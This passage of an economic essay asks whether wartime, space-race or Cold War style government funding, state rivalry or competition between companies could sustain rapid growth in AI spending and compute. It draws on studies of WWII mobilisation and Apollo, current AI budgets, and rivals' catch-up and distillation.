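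This contradicts the popular picture of a wartime production miracle. Field's 2025 reply to critics, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, defends 1941 and 1948 as the best years to compare. Both were effectively peacetime years, since about 95% of US defence spending for 1940–45 came after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Adding government-owned factories to the private capital stock, Field finds that capital grew 6.75% a year. Output per hour hardly grew, even though workers had more machinery. Total factor productivity had risen 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941. Had that pace continued, manufacturing would have been more than a third more productive in 1948 than it was.

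Field's main explanation is that factories had to switch suddenly to goods they had little experience making, and switch back a few years later. Shortages made matters worse. Companies hoarded materials, production lines stopped and started, and Japan cut off supplies of natural rubber.

Factory workers did learn as they went, and the cost of each aircraft or ship fell as output rose. Field argues that these falling costs are a misleading guide to productivity. A factory might make B-24s ever more cheaply, then stop, replace its machine tools and begin making B-29s, which cost about three times as much on average. Costs fall during each run, but productivity over the whole period depends on whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s. There was no market price to measure that, because the government was the buyer. After the war the factories stopped making most of these goods, so much of what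 the workers had learned lost its value.

Reviewers in a symposium on Field's book accepted much of his argument. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, called the book persuasively argued, but suggested that mobilisation had given Americans the confidence to tackle big problems. Field answered that too much confidence may also have led to the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 and to the Vietnam War.

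Meyer (2025), in *Commentary on The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, raised two measurement problems. A machine's value differs from the service it provides each year, and the wartime workforce included many people with little factory experience. Field replied that he had probably underestimated the growth in capital services, because the equipment was becoming newer and shorter-lived. Correcting this would make the fall in productivity larger. He also doubted that inexperience explained much, since the change in products had made older workers' skills less useful too.

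*Understating the economic consequences of wartime mobilization* (Geloso, 2025) offered supporting data from Canada. According to Field, the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced. Field's claim about the long run could still be true even if Gordon were right about the war years, because it requires only that most of the learning was specific to products that factories soon stopped making.

In another reply, *Comments on Alexander Field*, David Mitch asked what the war had done to corporate and federal research. Gross and Sampat had already studied part of that question in *America, Jump-started* (2020), which matched OSRD's contracts with patent records and compared groups of inventors in the same county and field. Before the war, patenting had followed similar paths in the groups that went on to receive more OSRD money and those that received less. By 1970 the most heavily funded groups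 produced 40–50% more patents a year than those that had received none.

Gross and Sampat's evidence suggests that the gap arose because wartime work drew firms and researchers to the same places, where they learned from one another and attracted others. They found that the gap did not depend on continued federal money. Neither patents that built directly on wartime inventions nor the later work of OSRD's own inventors and firms explains it.

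These results are compatible with Field's. He measures how efficiently all of manufacturing used its inputs up to 1948, while Gross and Sampat count patents in particular places up to 1970. OSRD's $536 million was also small beside the cost of the weapons. Making B-29s taught workers skills that few peacetime factories needed, but engineers who understood microwaves could use that knowledge in many new products. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of MIT, electronics inventions rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back almost to their old level, and then reached ten times that level by 1960.

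The evidence that the war had a lasting effect on invention is stronger for its direction than for its total amount. Some of the growth in funded places came from firms that moved there, so one county's gain can be another's loss. Gross and Sampat found that by 1970 American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the quarter of technologies with the most OSRD funding, which suggests that the war moved American research towards electronics and communications. The war also held some research back. In *Crisis Innovation* (2022), Gross and Sampat report that at its height the government kept more than half of patent applications secret in several sensitive fields, and up to 90% in some, which slowed inventors who might have built on them.

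The case that wartime funding brings lasting gains is therefore weaker than the case that it brings fast results, and the lasting gains took many years to appear. If a war pushed up AI spending, the main benefits might also come long after the spending peaked.

### AI and the wartime conditions

AI has grown quickly without a war, so the lack of wartime conditions cannot by itself slow it down. Wartime surges are still useful for judging whether emergency government funding could restore the pace if private investment levelled off.

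The table sets AI against six conditions that helped the American war effort.

| Condition | American war research | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A defined goal | Specific military problems, and for the bomb a working weapon | Clear for chips and data centres, disputed for general intelligence |
| One main buyer | The armed forces | Many companies and consumers, as well as governments |
| Urgency above profit | The state paid for speed | Companies hurry, but their investors expect a return |
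| Idle capacity | Some at first, then shortages from 1942 | Chips, memory and packaging already scarce |
| Existing science | Largely in place | A reliable trend, with little theory behind it |
| A clear end | Victory | None |

Gross and Sampat warn against treating the war as a general model. The people who ran OSRD wrote much of its history, and they had policies to promote. OSRD also had the rare advantages of a nearly unlimited budget, few rules and a director the president trusted. By OSRD's count, only dozens of American universities and hundreds of firms could do its research, which made them easier for one office to coordinate. Research ability is now spread across thousands of organisations worldwide.

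They also distinguish OSRD from the Manhattan Project, which had one technical goal and one customer. OSRD worked on dozens of problems at once for different parts of the armed forces, so it is the better comparison for AI, which also involves many projects and many users. But private companies buy and deploy most AI, while the military bought and deployed what OSRD developed.

Governments can fund a technology in a crisis even when it has many users. Gross and Sampat (2021), in *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*, examine Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The government paid for several kinds of vaccine in parallel, began paying for production before the trials had finished, and ordered doses in advance on behalf of everyone else. Three vaccines were in use in the United States by April 2021, whereas the fastest earlier vaccine had taken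 four years to develop. By then, the agency that handled most of the programme's money had signed Covid contracts worth $26.5 billion. Like the research effort in the Second World War, the programme relied on research from before the crisis.

A government could order AI systems in the same way, but it would have to decide what to order. Vaccine trials have a clear measure of success. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina argued that researchers did not agree on how they would recognise general intelligence, whereas everyone at the first atomic test knew that the bomb had worked.

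Martin and Halina gave four other reasons to reject the comparison:

- The Manhattan Project could draw on half a century of nuclear physics, but nobody understood the principles behind intelligence.
- Scientists fleeing Europe, and then the war, had put an unusual number of the world's best physicists to work on one goal, whereas AI researchers were scattered among companies with different aims.
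- The project received about $30 billion in 2019 money, and no AI project came close.
- Its scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first, and concerns about AI did not reach that level.

The point about money is now out of date. The largest AI companies spend far more on capital investment each year than the whole Manhattan Project cost. They divide the money among many sites and rival projects, but Nesov estimates that OpenAI's Abilene site alone is similar in scale to the Manhattan Project.

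Researchers still lack a theory of intelligence, but they have found that more compute makes models better in a fairly regular way. A government could therefore fund larger clusters with reasonable confidence that the models would improve. It could not predict what those models would be able to do, whereas physicists could predict what a bomb would do. A crash programme would be best at scaling up what developers already build and would have no obvious advantage in finding a better method.

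Martin and Halina's point about talent also still holds. By October 1941, OSRD had involved 78% of America's leading physicists. To involve the same share of AI researchers, a government would have to recruit them from competing companies, some of which are abroad, and probably without a war to persuade the researchers.

Spare industrial capacity may be the hardest condition to reproduce. American industry had slack before Pearl Harbor, and Field dates the change from surplus to shortage to 1942. A government AI programme would start with shortages, and new chip factories would take years to build however much the government spent.

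In an emergency, a government could also take over existing chips. OpenAI had about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so a single project using all the world's working AI compute would have had seven to ten times as much as OpenAI. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so this one-time gain would have equaled roughly a year and a half of growth. Field's findings suggest that part of the gain would be lost in the changeover, as engineers moved equipment and staff from familiar to unfamiliar work.

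Martin and Halina see one real similarity between the atomic bomb project and AI. Physicists in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb as a weapon and warned of an arms race, but officials used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect the people who build AI to have as little say over its use. They think the electrical grid is a better comparison, because it grew piecemeal, began with private companies and spread gradually into existing systems. If they are right, AI's growth depends much more on customers than on any national emergency.

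Crisis funding also stops quickly. OSRD's spending fell from $167.5 million in the financial year that ended in June 1945 to $17.9 million in the next, and the government closed the office in 1947. But federal research stayed above its pre-war level. The Navy, the new Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health took over OSRD's work. After inflation, the federal research budget in 2019 was about 50 times OSRD's peak, while the economy had grown about tenfold. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union after the war, and Mitch suggests that its new role as a superpower raised military spending permanently.

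## Funding driven by rivalry between states

The race to the Moon is the clearest example of funding driven by rivalry between states. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan used it as a model for the contest with China, as Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957. Two months later an American attempt to match it failed on live television. In 1958 the US government founded NASA to run civilian space programmes and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) to develop military ones. President Eisenhower wanted the United States to be among the leaders in space without an all-out race, but President Kennedy chose to race. In May 1961, when no American had yet orbited the Earth, he promised to land a man on the Moon before the decade ended.

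NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, according to Kantor and Whalley's economics working paper *Moonshot* (2023). That is about 50% a year, close to the rate at which the five big American cloud companies raised their capital spending in 2024. NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. Employment at the agency and its contractors grew tenfold between 1960 and 1965, to about 411,000.

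NASA's spending, adjusted for inflation, peaked in 1965, four years before the first Moon landing, probably because the agency had by then paid for much of the development and building work. Spending had fallen by more than half by the mid-1970s and never returned to its peak. From 1975 to the end of the century, NASA accounted for between 0.75% and 1% of federal spending.

Human spaceflight declined even more than the budget. American astronauts went from a 15-minute flight to a Moon landing in eight years. They landed six times between July 1969 and December 1972, but NASA cancelled the last three planned missions, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. No American flew in space from July 1975 to April 1981, when the shuttle began flying, and it could reach only low orbits. Satellites kept improving, partly because armed forces and telephone companies had their own uses for them.

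The slowdown looks milder in patents. NASA's annual patent count rose from 21 in 1961 to 256 in 1969 and has since stayed between about 150 and 300. By this count, the agency kept inventing at roughly its Apollo rate for decades, but the rate stopped rising.

### What the space race did for the economy

Politicians who call for new "moonshots" often promise wider economic benefits. That promise is hard to test because NASA hired firms that were already good at the work, and those firms might have grown anyway. Kantor and Whalley avoided this problem by looking at the race from the Soviet side.

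During the Cold War the CIA wrote regular estimates, now declassified, of Soviet space technology. Kantor and Whalley compared the scientific terms in these documents with the text of American patents from before 1958 to identify which industries in which counties had already been working on the things a space programme needs. Soviet engineers had no reason to choose technologies that would suit the prospects of firms in Ohio or California, so this measure doesn't depend on NASA's judgement of which firms were promising.

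Kantor and Whalley then followed 19 industries in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. They compared growth before and after the space race began, between places with much and little early space research, and between the two main space industries (transport equipment and electronics) and the rest. These comparisons keep a general boom in one county or industry from being counted as an effect of the race.

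The favoured firms grew by 35–50% in employment, output and capital, the two economists said in an American Economic Association interview, *Technological spillovers* (2025). But the gains did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The firms became larger without becoming much more productive, and the effects were no bigger around 1990 than in the 1960s.

Economists summarise the effect of public spending with a fiscal multiplier, the extra output that each extra dollar produces. In the published version of *Moonshot* (2025), Kantor and Whalley estimate a local multiplier of about 0.3, so a dollar of NASA money added about 30 cents of output. The usual figure for government spending is 0.6 to 0.8, according to Florida State University, where Kantor works. The 2023 version of the paper put the multiplier at 1.6. A revision that large is a reason not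 to rely on the exact number, but in both versions Kantor and Whalley find that NASA's spending did not raise productivity broadly.

Kantor argues that Apollo combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. The wartime research office similarly preferred work that scientists already knew how to attempt.

The study covers only manufacturing and leaves out the money NASA spent at universities and its own research centres. If the space programme helped to make integrated circuits cheaper for every factory in the country, the study would miss most of that benefit because it compares places. Apollo still reached its goal on time, and Whalley argues that people should judge it by how much they value having sent someone to the Moon.

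A programme that makes the economy richer helps to pay for its own growth. Apollo did little to enrich the economy, so its budget depended on the government's wish to win the space race, and that wish weakened as victory came closer. AI companies sell what they build, so AI has a source of money that Apollo never had.

### Cold War money for early AI

The Cold War also drove most of the funding for early AI research, though in this case the rivalry had no single goal. AI research began with private money, $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation for the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College where researchers set out their plans for the field. Military funders soon took over, as the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic and that many regard as the first successful AI program.

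In 1962 ARPA opened an office for computing research, whose funding turned AI from a few small projects into a large field. The office concentrated its money on MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. J.C.R. Licklider, who ran it, justified the work as key to better military command systems but let researchers choose their own problems. One MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

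During the Vietnam War, Congress became uneasy about the armed forces' influence on universities, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted the Defense Department to funding research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI for the British research council, and American officials began to question the field too.

Many histories describe the period that followed as the first "AI winter", but the evidence suggests something milder in the United States. Funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not fall much, but DARPA's managers now wanted interim reports and tangible results. They moved funds out of robotics, which hurt a large laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute. They also ended a speech-recognition programme in 1976, after five years at $3 million a year, and dropped a planned second phase. Researchers at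 IBM and elsewhere continued to work on speech, and the leading dictation software of the late 1990s descended from a system that two students had built as part of the DARPA programme.

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first AI winter. Tighter funding at a few famous laboratories therefore did not shrink the field, but research may still have slowed, since membership measures interest in a field much better than it measures results.

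Military funding returned in 1983, when DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Program and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. Federal funding for AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The programme's managers wanted an automated assistant for pilots, a self-driving land vehicle and a system for managing air battles. Contractors struggled to meet the milestones, and the government became more interested in other uses of fast computers. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, then fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the National Research Council does not link the budget cut to the collapse.

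The Cold War kept American AI research going for more than thirty years, far longer than the race to the Moon lasted, but it never funded growth like Apollo's. Haigh attributes the field's vulnerability to its concentration in a few laboratories, its need for expensive computers and its lack of anything to sell. A few laboratories still dominate AI and its computers are still very expensive, but it now has paying customers.

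### What governments spend on AI now

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at almost any mental task. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations.

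Public spending still falls far short of that ambition. The table draws on Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the White House and reports on the Pentagon's budget request.

| Source of money | Amount | Period or status |
|---|---|---|
| US federal contracts and grants for AI | $20.4 billion | 2013–2024 |
| European governments' contracts for AI | $3.7 billion | 2013–2024 |
| Chinese government investment funds, in AI firms | About $184 billion | 2000–2023 |
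| Genesis Mission, an American programme on AI for science | More than $5 billion | Announced in July 2026 |
| Pentagon, AI and joint command systems | $58.5 billion | Requested for 2027 |
| Private investment in AI in the United States | $285.9 billion | 2025 |

Twelve years of US federal AI contracts and grants add up to about a fourteenth of one year's private investment. China's state funds are much larger, at $184 billion over 24 years, according to the economy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. But Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than that on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The same chapter puts American private investment at 23 times China's.

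Some American programmes also involve less new money than their announcements suggest. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes contributions from more than 15 agencies. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, found that most of the money for the mission's research challenges came from the Energy Department's ordinary budget. The administration asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the department, but the House spending bill left the office unfunded, according to the House Science Committee.

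The Pentagon's plans would be a real change if Congress funded them. MeriTalk reports that the $58.5 billion includes $46 billion for a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon also wants $54.6 billion for research and development at its autonomous warfare group, about 240 times what the group received in 2026, but only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the base budget. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the whole $1.5 trillion request relies on Congress passing $350 billion of it through reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills. Much of this money would buy drones and the software that coordinates them, which would do little to enlarge the training runs of leading models.

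Pethokoukis (2025) notes in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* that in the 1960s the American government funded research and development worth about 2% of GDP and businesses about 1%, and that the two have since swapped places. A rivalry that works through federal budgets now affects a smaller share of the country's research than it did when NASA was growing.

### Whether the race is real

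People who want the United States to race to build AGI argue that the first country to do so could gain lasting dominance. *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, made this case, and officials in the Biden administration reached similar views. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that democracies must build AGI before authoritarian states do, according to *Against racing to AGI* (2025).

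The sceptics' best evidence, set out in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, is China's own conduct. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Nor has the Chinese government pooled the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would need. The article also describes how American companies used fear of China. In 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official concluded that the story was a sales pitch.

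The evidence has limits. Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The sceptical publications also come from fewer people than their number suggests. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on the study behind Transformer's article and is also the source of the statement in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that the race began as a fiction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, shares two of its three authors with the earlier *Against racing to AGI*. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing, but that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

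Government funding depends more on whether a state believes it is in a race than on whether it is in one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and used it to justify a large build-up, but the Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of long-range missiles. Belief in an AI race with China could increase American funding in the same way, whatever China is doing.

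So far, belief in a race with China has mostly brought companies lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how politicians and companies cite China when they oppose regulation at home. OpenAI's proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times to support requests such as faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Easier permits could speed up construction that companies already want, but they don't fund it.

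Rivalry could also help sustain private spending indirectly. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Bego (2026) suggests that governments may feel pressure to support the AI market for strategic reasons, which could keep spending high for longer than investors alone would. She calls her forecasts speculative and also considers the opposite outcome, in which a fall in AI shares leads countries to choose cheaper models that are good enough for most uses.

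### What a national project could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how far a full American programme could push training compute. They imagined a project that the government starts, that pools private companies' chips, and that takes about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the space programme did at its peak. They used 0.8% of GDP, the peak for the whole of NASA and about twice Apollo's own share, which comes to $244 billion a year. Their calculation has four steps:

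1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on computing hardware.
2. Price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, so the three years together buy about four times as much compute as the first year alone.
3. Nvidia's H100 chip gives 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP a second per dollar. At that starting price, the project ends up with hardware that can do about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP a second.
4. The project trains one model for 100 days at 40% of the hardware's full speed, using 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. The result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

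Berg and Ho checked this estimate against a projection of Nvidia's sales to American buyers. If one project took nearly all of those chips, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and could reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the settings from step 4, the same chips would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute and two years ahead of the trend.

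Such a run would need 7.4 GW of power, about six times what the largest AI site drew in November 2026. Berg and Ho thought a determined government could supply it. American companies already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired plants for 2027, and emergency powers would let the government give the project first claim on equipment.

They also listed ways the estimate could be too high. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its chips. Large purchases would push up chip prices. The 2 × 10²⁹ run would be about 500 times larger than any before it, but developers normally learn to manage bigger runs in stages. OpenAI's much smaller step to GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more staff effort than the company expected.

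By late 2026 companies were already spending more than the $244 billion that Berg and Ho's project would have spent. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* puts projected AI investment in the United States at close to $600 billion for 2026, about two and a half times as much. The five largest spenders' worldwide capital expenditure is about three times the project's. But the largest single site had the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s, about an eighteenth as many as the project would have had.

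Pooling the rival companies' chips is therefore the main thing a government could still add. Berg and Ho estimate that this would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, a one-time gain equal to about a year's growth.

A government that tried to replace lost growth with cash would have to spend much more. Suppose the five companies' capex levelled off at the $1.09 trillion that Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027, and the government wanted the total to double in 2028, roughly as capex is doing in 2026. It would have to add $1.09 trillion, about 3.4% of GDP and more than eight times Apollo's peak share. That is nearly as much as the $1.15 trillion the Pentagon has requested through the yearly budget for 2027. To double the total again in 2029, the government would have to pay three times as much as in 2028.

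### How rivalry slows progress

Rival states also try to hold each other back, and some of their measures have slowed their own companies. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

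The withdrawal lasted 19 days and covered finished models, so it probably did little to slow Anthropic's research. Repeated orders would matter more, because a company that might lose its best product at short notice is a riskier investment, and AI budgets depend on investors.

The chip controls affect China more. The United States began broadly restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese labs responded partly by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed American licences for such chips, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

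On October 16, 2026, China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers running a restricted model overseas but not access through websites and apps, and that it exempts technology that is already public. Until China adopts a final list, exporters must register in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

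Chip controls may do little to slow the development of the world's leading models, because chips are scarce and those that Chinese labs cannot rent will go to other customers. Limits on sharing methods could slow it more. Meta's engineers studied DeepSeek's techniques after the Chinese lab released its reasoning model R1, and DeepSeek had built some versions of R1 on Meta's Llama models. If both governments restricted such exchanges, researchers in each country would have to rediscover more of what those in the other already knew. Arbel and Tokson point out, however, that scarce chips push Chinese labs to find more efficient methods, which can then spread to everyone.

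### A race with no finish line

Kennedy's race to the Moon had a goal that anyone could recognise. Arbel and Tokson argue that the AI race has no such endpoint, because military and commercial abilities keep accumulating and rivals copy them quickly. For example, DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

A rivalry with no clear end point gives a government no obvious time to stop spending. Each country's spending also gives the other a reason to spend, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. Cold War AI research supports the idea that such rivalries last. American military funding for AI continued through the Vietnam War, the disappointments of the 1970s and the missed milestones of the 1980s, while NASA's budget fell sharply within a decade of its peak.

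An open-ended rivalry tends to support a steady budget, but the pace of AI depends on a growing one. Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing helped justify an eightfold increase in NASA's budget in five years. It is harder to justify such an increase when nobody can say what project the money will complete, or when a lead over a rival lasts only months.

Some people think the race to AGI could have a winner, because the first country to build it might use it to improve AI so quickly that nobody else could catch up. A government that believed this might spend on the scale of the Apollo program or beyond. American officials have disagreed about whether reaching AGI first is the goal. Many in the Biden administration thought it was, and tried to deny China the chips to compete. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology,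 a goal that depends more on exports than on larger training runs.

Rivalry can also fade without a victory. In May 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Talks could reduce the pressure to spend, though the Cold War powers kept building weapons during years of negotiations over them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Spending figures support him, since companies supply most of the money. They also have more immediate rivals than China.

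## Competition between AI companies

A state can fund a rivalry from taxes for as long as its leaders think the cost worthwhile, but a company eventually has to earn the money back or keep persuading investors that it will. Unlike states, companies can also leave a race by merging with a rival, going bankrupt or switching to other products. Fear of a rival can still push a company to spend more than it would otherwise think sensible. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, observed that companies kept raising AI spending despite doubts about the returns, because they said they could not risk missing the opportunity.

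### Competition and research

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1943 that competition weakens the motive for research. Companies pay for research in the hope of a period of extra profit, which ends sooner when rivals copy quickly. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist's motive is weak too, because profits from its new product mostly replace profits it already earns. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, describe how later economists combined the two ideas by looking at how much an innovation adds to a company's existing profit.

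The invented figures below show why the answer depends on where a company stands. They give yearly profits in an industry with two firms.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm, when their products are equally good | $10 million | $2 million |
| A firm one step ahead | $15 million | $14 million |
| A firm one step behind | $1 million | $0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead of an equal rival | $5 million | $12 million |
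| Gain from catching up with a leader | $9 million | $2 million |

Strong competition makes evenly matched firms more eager to pull ahead, because they earn so little while they are tied. But it discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would only return it to a price war.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an economy in which competition encourages evenly matched firms to innovate but discourages firms that have fallen behind. When competition is weak, laggards catch up and evenly matched firms have little reason to try to pull ahead. Most industries therefore contain evenly matched firms, which more competition would push to innovate. When competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other stops trying to catch up. Most industries then have a leader and a laggard, and more competition discourages the laggard further.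 Innovation therefore rises with competition up to a point and then falls, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

To test the model, they used 311 companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, scoring an industry 1 if its prices only just covered costs. Innovation peaked at a score of about 0.95, a margin of about 5%, and the typical industry was close to that peak. To allow for the possibility that innovation affects competition, they used changes in competition that came from British privatisations, the European single market and merger rulings, and the curve kept its shape.

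Other studies have found different relationships between competition and innovation. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found that innovation among American manufacturers fell slightly as competition rose. He suggested that American firms were further apart technologically than British ones, so more of them would be laggards. Griffith and Van Reenen also describe a Spanish study that found a positive relationship, which its researchers explain by the strong reason laggards have to improve when they would otherwise go bankrupt. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the original data and still found an upside-down U, but only on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Griffith and Van Reenen judge that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and that the average effect of competition is more often positive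 than negative, though their judgement is not neutral because Griffith worked on the 2005 paper.

The curve itself is of little use for understanding AI. A lab that loses money would score above 1, past the point of perfect competition. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives research costs as the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable, and heavy research spending is hardly a sign that competition has removed the motive for research. The model also assumes that a leader never innovates, because its rival would automatically learn the older technology, whereas leading AI labs release new models every few months. The reasoning behind the curve is more useful, and raises the questions of how quickly rivals catch up and how much a lab earns before they do.

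### How quickly rivals catch up

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. When Stewart reviewed the record in July 2026, no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. These figures track individual models, so a lead also ends when a company beats its own best model. Even so, the leading labs are in nearly the same position as the level firms in the table.

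Developers of open-weight models are a second group of competitors, slightly behind the first. They publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and many hosting companies can sell access to them. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best of these models were three months behind the best closed models on its index, and in May 2026 it put the lag at four months. The lag is longer for some abilities. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months in October 2026, while a British government institute estimated four to seven (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranked third on an independent index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

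Once rivals match a model, its price falls. OpenAI has said that the cost of a given level of ability drops about 40-fold a year, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Warns of 'Potentially Catastrophic' Superintelligence Risk, Outlines Safety Push*. At that rate, the price of what a lab sells today would fall by about 70% in four months. OpenAI has an interest in advertising cheap AI, but Epoch AI's estimate that DeepSeek's R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost also suggests that costs fall quickly.

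Matching a model also takes less and less training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. That is a 2.5- to 4-fold drop every four months. The estimate is based on the model trained with the least compute at each level of ability, so it describes the most efficient imitators rather than typical ones.

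Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and earns $250 million a month, after running costs, until cheaper rivals match it. It recovers its training cost in four months. If the next model costs 2.35 times as much, in line with Nesov's estimate of how fast the cost of leading systems is growing, recovering that cost takes more than nine months at the same income. If rivals still catch up in four months, the model has to earn almost $590 million a month. Labs keep some customers after rivals catch up, so they need somewhat less than this. But as long as the lag stays about the same, training budgets can keep multiplying only if income multiplies nearly as fast.

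Fast imitation also gives a lab a reason to spend on a new model, because its current one will soon earn very little and replacing it gives up almost no revenue. Whether the new model is worth its cost depends on how much customers will pay for a few months of extra ability, which can't be inferred from the falling price of older abilities.

### Copying through distillation

A company can also catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Researchers can distil DeepSeek's R1 with only about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

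Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold but probably not tenfold. Smaller copies are less able. R1 scored 79.8% on problems from a difficult school mathematics competition, while versions of Alibaba's Qwen trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 55.5% with 7 billion. Small copies also tend to know fewer facts. A company that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

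Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Distillation would narrow that gap without closing it, and it mainly helps companies catch up. A lab that wants to lead has to pay for its own experiments and large training runs. This protects the leaders' income a little and gives each of them a reason to keep buying compute.

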